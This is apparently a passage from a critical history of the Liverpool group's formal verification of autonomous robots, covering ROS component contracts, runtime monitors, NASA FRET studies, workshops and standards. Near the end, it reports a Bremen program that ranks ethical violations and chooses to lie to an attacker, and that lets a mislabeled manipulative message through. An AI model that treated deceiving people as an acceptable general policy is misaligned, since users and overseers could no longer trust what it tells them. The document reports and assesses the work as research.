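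If the success rates disagree, the model, the simulator, the experiment or the requirement needs rechecking. The team first compared PRISM with the simulator, then revised its models and tests to bring the rates into agreement. This is a sensible way to find mistakes that one method alone would miss. But agreement reached through revision is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt, because people tend to stop looking for errors once the numbers match. The study also covered only a typical case, in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to work.

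### The case for several methods

By 2018 Matt Luckcuck, Marie Farrell, Rafael Cardoso and Angelo Ferrando were working with Fisher and Dennis at Liverpool. Their funding came largely from three British research hubs for robots in hazardous places: RAIN for nuclear sites, ORCA for offshore structures and FAIR-SPACE for space.

Luckcuck and Farrell led the 2019 survey, with Dennis, Dixon and Fisher. They searched Google Scholar in May 2018 for work from the previous decade, examined 156 papers and kept 63. Of these, 32 used model checking, 10 used a software framework with verification built in, and eight combined formal methods. Theorem proving and runtime monitoring each appeared in three papers. Some papers fall into more than one category.

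Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that model checking is popular because it is automatic and easy to explain as a kind of exhaustive testing. The count of 32 papers is a poor measure of the group's influence because at least eight of them were by Fisher and his collaborators.

The survey found that robot developers tended to see formal methods as a complicated extra step that delayed a project without improving the product. They had little guidance on which method to choose, and a model written for one tool often would not work in another. Few projects produced runnable code from a verified model, and those that did often failed to make clear how the code related to the model. Researchers also rarely shared their models and code.

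Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, had already argued that no single method could solve these problems. Model checking can work directly on a program but becomes harder as the number of states grows. Theorem proving avoids that problem but usually works on a simplified description of the program. Neither is much use for an image classifier, which has to be tested. A robot may contain parts suited to each of these methods, and each layer of its software relies on the layers below.

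The argument is convincing for whole robots, but a developer who cares about one critical component may still need only one method. Combining methods also requires someone to show that the separate results fit together. Farrell and colleagues found only one-off examples, such as the platoon, and no general framework for doing this with robots.

### A contract for each part

The group proposed giving every component an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the component may assume and what it must guarantee in return. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents a short first version of the method. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, version dated August 2026) gives the full method.

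It is designed for ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which a robot's program is a set of nodes that exchange messages over named channels called topics. The main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. It should visit each point, but return to the entrance if it finds dangerous radiation. The simulation already existed, and the team added a Gwendolen agent to make the decisions.

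ROS can draw a graph of all the nodes and their connections. The verifier simplifies this graph by hand, merging related nodes and leaving out reliable ones that do not affect the requirements. For the rover, four nodes remained. Localisation estimates the rover's position, Navigation drives it to a point, Radiation Sensor classifies readings as green, orange or red, and Agent decides what to do next.

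**Writing the contracts.** Each contract uses first-order logic, which can make statements about "every" point or "some" point. One of the Agent's guarantees, slightly simplified, is that for every inspection point i:

(at(i) ∧ ¬inspected(i)) ⇒ command = inspect(i)

If the rover is at a point it has not inspected, the Agent tells it to inspect that point. The team writes such contracts in RCL, the ROS Contract Language, which also records the topic that carries each input and output.

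**Combining the contracts.** A node's contract means that if its input satisfies the assumption, its output will eventually satisfy the guarantee. Suppose that node 1 sends its output to node 2. The simplest rule, R1, starts from three facts:

- Assume₁ ⇒ ◇Guarantee₁
- Assume₂ ⇒ ◇Guarantee₂
- Guarantee₁ ⇒ Assume₂

The conclusion is that Assume₁ ⇒ ◇Guarantee₂. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length. R2 covers a node whose output goes to several others, R3 covers a node that takes input from several others, and R4 combines these rules to handle loops.

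Luckcuck and colleagues applied R3 to the rover because the Agent receives input from both Navigation and Radiation Sensor. They had to show that the guarantees of those two nodes imply the Agent's assumption. The Agent assumes only that the radiation status is green, orange or red, which is always true because the status has no other possible values. They concluded that if the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the Agent's guarantees will eventually hold.

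That tests the rules only very lightly. The last step, from the Agent's guarantees to the mission requirements, is an argument in English, and the two do not fully match. The requirements are for the rover to keep inspecting unless radiation is "red", but under the contract it also goes back when radiation is "orange".

**Checking the nodes.** The verifier then picks a method for each node, with the contract as the target:

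| Node | Main promise | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reports exactly one position | Code review |
| Navigation | Reports arrival when the rover reaches its destination | 47 runs in simulation |
| Agent | Inspects, moves on or returns to the entrance as required | Model checking with AJPF |
| Radiation Sensor | Classifies each reading correctly | Proof by hand |

The team reviewed Localisation's code because the simulator had no sensor noise, so an experiment would have revealed little. They proved that a short model of the Radiation Sensor node assigns green below 120, orange from 120 to just under 250, and red from 250 upwards.

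In the Navigation tests, the rover stopped on average 21.4 centimetres from its destination. Luckcuck and colleagues judged that the node met its contract, because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each direction. But that tolerance allows a distance of at most about 35 centimetres, measured diagonally, and the worst run ended 43 centimetres away. At least one run missed the target, although an error in the estimated position might explain it. The reported standard deviation of four millimetres must be a mistake, since distances ranging from 8 to 43 centimetres over 47 runs require a standard deviation nearly ten times as large.

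AJPF's property language has no "for every", so the team turned a guarantee about all the inspection points into a separate property for each one. The program's "inspect" action does not name a point, so with a direct translation of the guarantee, a rover that skipped point 4 and inspected point 5 would still satisfy the property for point 4. To catch such cases, the team added a check that used the Agent's beliefs about what it had inspected.

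The last part of the method is runtime verification, which checks the running robot against its specification. A tool called VANDA reads the RCL contracts and generates a monitor for each node. The monitors run in ROSMonitoring, a framework that Ferrando, Cardoso, Fisher and others published in 2020. Each monitor is an extra ROS node that reads the relevant messages and publishes an error if they break a guarantee.

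For the inspection guarantee above, the monitor checks that the rover is not at the point, has already inspected it, or has received the command to inspect it. The Agent originally stored some of this information only internally, so the team had to make it publish its beliefs to a topic. Over 30 runs, the monitors made almost no difference to the rover's speed.

VANDA generates monitors for guarantees but not for assumptions. If one node sends bad data to another, the monitor on the sender should catch it. But if an assumption about the outside world turns out to be false, a monitor might report a broken guarantee even though the software is not at fault.

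### Which links remain informal

The monitors are generated automatically from the contracts, but people make most of the other connections. They simplify the ROS graph, apply the combining rules and translate each contract into the language of the chosen method. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a contract and the check on its node is not formal. They accept this so that verifiers can use any suitable method, including testing.

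The rover's contract shows the risk. One guarantee should send the rover to the entrance if radiation is dangerous or no inspection points remain. But the formula covers every number i, not just the rover's current location, and its condition is met if any i has no point i + 1. A large enough i never has a next point, so the formula taken literally always sends the rover to the entrance. The AJPF properties express the intended meaning, and the generated monitor omits the faulty condition, so neither check tested the contract as written. Because the rover behaves sensibly, an exact translation into AJPF would have failed and exposed the error.

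The looser link lets developers replace a node without rewriting its contract. The team demonstrated this by writing a second version of the Agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proving that it met guarantees corresponding to those in the contract. Developers would still have to rewrite that version by hand before it could run as a ROS node.

The method has other limits. The rules assume that a node handles one input at a time and that outputs remain available until another node needs them. RCL covers topics but not the other ways in which ROS nodes communicate. To see how widely the method might apply, Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 papers from their earlier survey. They judged the method suitable for the systems in 20 papers, only three of which verified ROS nodes. Another 20 papers involved swarms or other distributed systems with no fixed number of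 members, which the rules cannot handle.

It is also unclear how much confidence the combined result deserves. Cardoso and colleagues proposed that confidence should rise with the number of methods applied to each component, since a proof usually covers a simplified model while a test can run the real code. The number of methods is a crude measure, because three weak checks may justify less confidence than one strong check. The 2026 version leaves the question to future work, and under its rules, a contract counts as equally true whether the evidence for it is a proof or a code review.

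## Where the researchers and their methods went, from 2019

By August 2026 the six researchers who invented the contract method, Luckcuck and colleagues, had moved from Liverpool to four other universities in Britain and Italy. If researchers at Nottingham or Modena use one of the group's methods, someone who helped invent it may have brought it there. Any test of the group's influence therefore has to start by tracing where its members moved.

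### Students and employees

Fisher's doctoral students did little of the robot work. The University of Liverpool's *Teaching* page lists ten people whose PhDs he helped to supervise, though the list stops in about 2008. Dixon is the first, and her thesis, *Strategies for Temporal Resolution*, is dated October 1996, a year later than on her staff page. Most of the others worked on temporal proof or agent programming, and none of the thesis titles mentions robots.

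Most of the people who worked on the robot research were employed on grants. Dennis held four grant-funded posts in a row at Liverpool between 2006 and 2019, each on a different project. She became a lecturer there in 2019 and moved to Manchester in 2020. Maryam Kamali, who led the work on vehicle platoons, was a Liverpool researcher on Verifiable Autonomy, a project shared with Sheffield and the University of the West of England.

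Webster completed his PhD at Liverpool in 2008, on mathematical models of reproduction in computer viruses and artificial life. His early papers, mostly with Grant Malcolm, are about classifying and detecting computer viruses. He then worked on several funded projects, including ones on agent model checking and on robots for homes, offshore sites and space. Webster's *Research* page lists papers up to 2021 and an association with Liverpool John Moores University, but no current post.

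The Liverpool laboratory became the Autonomy and Verification Network, which Fisher leads, so that people could keep working together after they left. Dixon was a professor at Liverpool until June 2020 and then joined Manchester. The dispersal was well under way by 2021, when *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) listed five addresses for its 17 authors. Farrell and Luckcuck spent time at Maynooth University in Ireland, and Ferrando at Genoa.

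According to the University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification* page, Fisher, Dennis, Dixon and Farrell are at Manchester in 2026, and Dennis heads the research area. Luckcuck is at Nottingham, Cardoso at Aberdeen, and Ferrando at Modena and Reggio Emilia. Sven Linker, who wrote the 2018 platoon paper with Kamali and Fisher, works for the German company Kernkonzept.

### A rover checked with NASA's tools

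*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Liverpool researchers applied different methods to different parts of a simulated Mars rover, which visits three waypoints in whichever order is safe. The contract method was one way to combine such results, and a collaboration with NASA's Ames Research Center produced another.

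In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, combined the verification results in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. As their example, they invented a rover that explores a square grid indoors, inspects squares that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary.

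They listed 25 hazards. The most serious were losing the rover and ending the inspection too early. From these two they derived three main requirements: the rover must never run out of battery, must never hit an obstacle, and must visit every hot square it can reach. More detailed requirements brought the total to 28.

To write these down, they used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET. The user fills in a sentence template with a component, the word "shall" and a response, plus an optional scope, condition and timing. FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic and draws a diagram of what it means. One requirement concerns the rover's goal reasoning agent (GRA), which picks the next destination:

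`if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition`

FRET translates this as:

H((recharge ∧ (Y¬recharge ∨ FTP)) ⇒ goal = chargePosition)

H means "at every moment up to now", Y means "at the previous moment", and FTP is true only at the first moment. The part in the inner brackets limits the requirement to the instant when the recharge flag switches on, so the formula would still hold if the agent later chose another goal while the flag was still on. The English version requires the charging station as the next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true", which could mean either the instant the flag switches on or the whole time it is on. Bourbouh and colleagues found many such ambiguities in requirements that had looked straightforward.

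They then ran Kind2, a model checker, on a model of the rover's design. It took less than 20 seconds to show that the rover never runs out of battery. Checking that the rover visits every hot square took minutes on a 3 × 3 grid and hours on a 4 × 4 grid, and on larger grids the check had not finished after several days. The researchers could not check the collision requirement for the whole system because they had no model of the vision component.

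They switched to Event-B, a method based on set theory and proof, for the route planner. They proved, among other things, that no planned route contains an obstacle and that the rover picks the shortest plan. The model doesn't list individual squares, so these results hold for a grid of any size.

The 4 × 4 limit still applied to the requirement that had caused the trouble, visiting every hot square. That requirement is not among the six that Bourbouh and colleagues list as encoded in Event-B. Luckcuck and colleagues add that the Event-B proof concerned a simplified planner instead of the original design model, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

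People also had to check by hand that the models in the different tools described the same rover. The assurance case explicitly includes this check as a claim that needs support, but it does not make the check more rigorous.

The study used neither Gwendolen nor AJPF, and mentions Gwendolen only as an alternative. The group contributed its experience with robots and its argument for combining methods, while three of the four main tools came from NASA. The study also influenced one NASA tool, CoCoSim, which prepares design models for Kind2. Work on the rover showed that CoCoSim could not accept components that had not yet been implemented, so its developers extended it to do so.

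### Gripping a dead rocket stage

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) starts from an existing program, whereas the NASA team could design their rover with verification in mind. Nikos Mavrakis and Yang Gao had written the program to help a robot arm catch spent rocket stages in orbit. It takes a cloud of three-dimensional points from a camera, finds smooth patches on the rocket's nozzle, and picks the best place to grip.

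The researchers drew a model of the hardware and software, reorganised the program slightly as a result, and wrote 20 requirements in FRET. They then rewrote the gripping algorithm in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the grip it selects is valid and the best available by the program's own criteria.

The proof covers the Dafny version. The original Python program calls library functions that Dafny lacks, so the researchers wrote simplified replacements. One replacement discards points that are too far away. The researchers needed to prove that it never returns an empty point cloud, so they made it return the unfiltered cloud whenever the filter would remove everything. The proof does not show that the Python function does the same.

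They monitored the running system with ROSMonitoring, the group's own framework, in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had injected. Tests on the rig also revealed hardware limits affecting requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop. This finding is a better argument for combining methods than most of the group's examples.

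The requirements still needed care. One requires that the service vehicle's position never equal its target's. If a position is a single point, this permits a collision, because two solid objects touch before their centres coincide.

Farrell and Luckcuck went on using FRET with colleagues at Maynooth. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects, including one on a jet-engine controller for which Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English. The researchers expanded these to 42 after talking to the company's experts and studying its test cases. They also formalised 121 requirements for a hospital ventilator.

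One engine requirement is that the controller "shall satisfy" its control objectives if there are sensor faults while the engine is tracking the pilot's commands. FRET treats a requirement without a stated time as "eventually", so this one sets no deadline. The group had encountered the same weakness when it translated the Rules of the Air. FRET can automatically produce input for a model checker and some runtime monitors, but Farrell and colleagues still had to translate requirements into Event-B and Dafny by hand.

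### Two workshops and a joint meeting

Former Liverpool colleagues also run two of the field's regular meetings. The Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS) belongs to the formal methods community, while the Workshop on Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy (AREA) draws researchers in software agents and cognitive robotics. Farrell and colleagues say that FMAS often lacks detailed industrial-scale cases, and that people at AREA tend not to know what formal methods can do.

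The organisers of both workshops, Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and Cardoso, all came from the group. They brought about 30 people together at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands from 10 to 14 June 2024. Fisher, Dennis and Dixon took part, along with researchers from York, Utrecht, Karlsruhe, Vanderbilt and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The report appeared on 25 June 2026.

Eleven case studies guided the discussion, and five came from the group and its partners:

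- the debris gripper
- the Care-O-bot home assistant
- the BERT 2 handover robot
- a simulated warehouse from a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where ROSMonitoring checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker
- a small wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, with an independent safety system running beside its main controls

Five out of 11 is a large share, but it reflects the organisers' contacts as well as the importance of the work. The methods listed for each case are more informative. Program model checking, the group's original speciality, appears only for the nuclear robot, one of the group's own cases. Runtime verification appears in four cases, including an underwater vehicle from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

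The report also puts contract languages for components and the automatic generation of monitors 10 to 20 years away. RCL and VANDA already do both for ROS, but the report's goals are contracts that can express uncertainty and monitors that can follow a system as it changes. RCL and VANDA's own developers therefore do not think they have solved the problem. The report puts broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away.

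### Standards

IEEE 7009-2024 is an international standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Fail-safe design aims to ensure that a machine does no harm when part of it breaks. Fisher lists the standard on his home page and describes himself as "involved in" work on fail-safe design at both the IEEE and the British Standards Institution (BSI). He does not specify his role or identify any part of the text as his own.

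Two colleagues have held more clearly defined positions on other standards. Dennis's CV lists membership of the working group for IEEE P7001, on transparency in autonomous systems, and Dixon lists membership of the BSI's robotics committee. Membership lets the group contribute to drafting, but it does not show that a standard requires, or even recommends, the group's methods.

### What outsiders did with the ideas

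The recent work that most clearly echoes the group's ethics research comes from Bremen. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose that developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should express selected moral values as properties that a program can check. These properties would be used throughout a model's development and when the model chooses actions.

Their demonstration program gives each property a priority and counts how many properties each action violates at each priority level. Of two actions, it selects the one with fewer violations at the highest level where the counts differ. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. The program selects a lie, which violates only truthfulness (priority 50), over the truth, which would endanger a life (priority 100).

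The group's Ethan agents choose the least bad plan in a similar way. Drechsler and Plump cite Dennis and colleagues as having shown that such choices can be verified, and say they build on the general idea, which they also attribute to two other pairs of researchers. They wrote their own program in C and used neither Ethan nor AJPF.

They also handle ties differently. If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that its ethical model cannot decide, so that a person can step in. Like Ethan, the Bremen program relies on something else to label each action correctly, so it passes a manipulative message labeled "not manipulative". Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this weakness.

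*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, by Dyoub and Lisi (2025) in Bari, draws less on the group's work. It describes the group's verified consequence engine as one of the few ethical systems with a formal evaluation, but uses a different method. Dyoub and Lisi write ethical rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, and convert them into a kind of network called a fuzzy Petri net. They use the network to find rules that are missing, redundant, circular or contradictory.

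Their choice of logic accounts for the degree of a violation, which Ethan's ranking leaves out. But their check differs in kind, because it looks for faults in the set of rules rather than in the program that applies them. For this strand of the group's work, the Bari paper counts only as a citation.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) also discusses the NASA rover study, which combined FRET, design models and Event-B proofs. The paper compares that approach with its own at length, and much of the comparison concerns FRET, NASA's tool.

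### Work that grew up separately

Some of the group's apparent influence has other sources. Farrell and Mavrakis's paper on the gripper cites a 2006 framework by Brat and colleagues for autonomous spacecraft. The framework divided the software into layers for planning, execution and basic functions, used assume-guarantee reasoning, and combined model checking and other analysis with testing. That was 12 years before the Liverpool researchers argued that robots need several methods. Guillaume Brat of NASA Ames later co-authored the rover study, so the NASA partners did not have to learn the idea from Liverpool.

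Contracts for robot software also have several origins. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a ROS safety working group that attaches contracts to C++ functions. They also describe Drona, a robot programming toolset that tests components against assumptions and guarantees. Unlike VANDA's monitors, Drona then checks at runtime whether the assumptions still hold.

RoboChart, which researchers at the University of York helped to develop, is the most substantial separate line of work. An engineer describes a robot's behaviour as a diagram of states and the transitions between them. Software tools can then check the diagram by model checking or theorem proving and generate C++ code from it. The group's method for ROS instead starts with a robot that has already been built and adds contracts to it. RoboChart's code generator does not yet install its output in ROS automatically.

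One of the other six case studies at the 2024 meeting used RoboChart to model a drone that finds a fire on a building's wall and sprays it. Its developers generated simulations from their models and tested whether the real drone behaved as the models predicted. Ana Cavalcanti, Pedro Ribeiro and Jim Woodcock, three of RoboChart's six original authors, attended the meeting.
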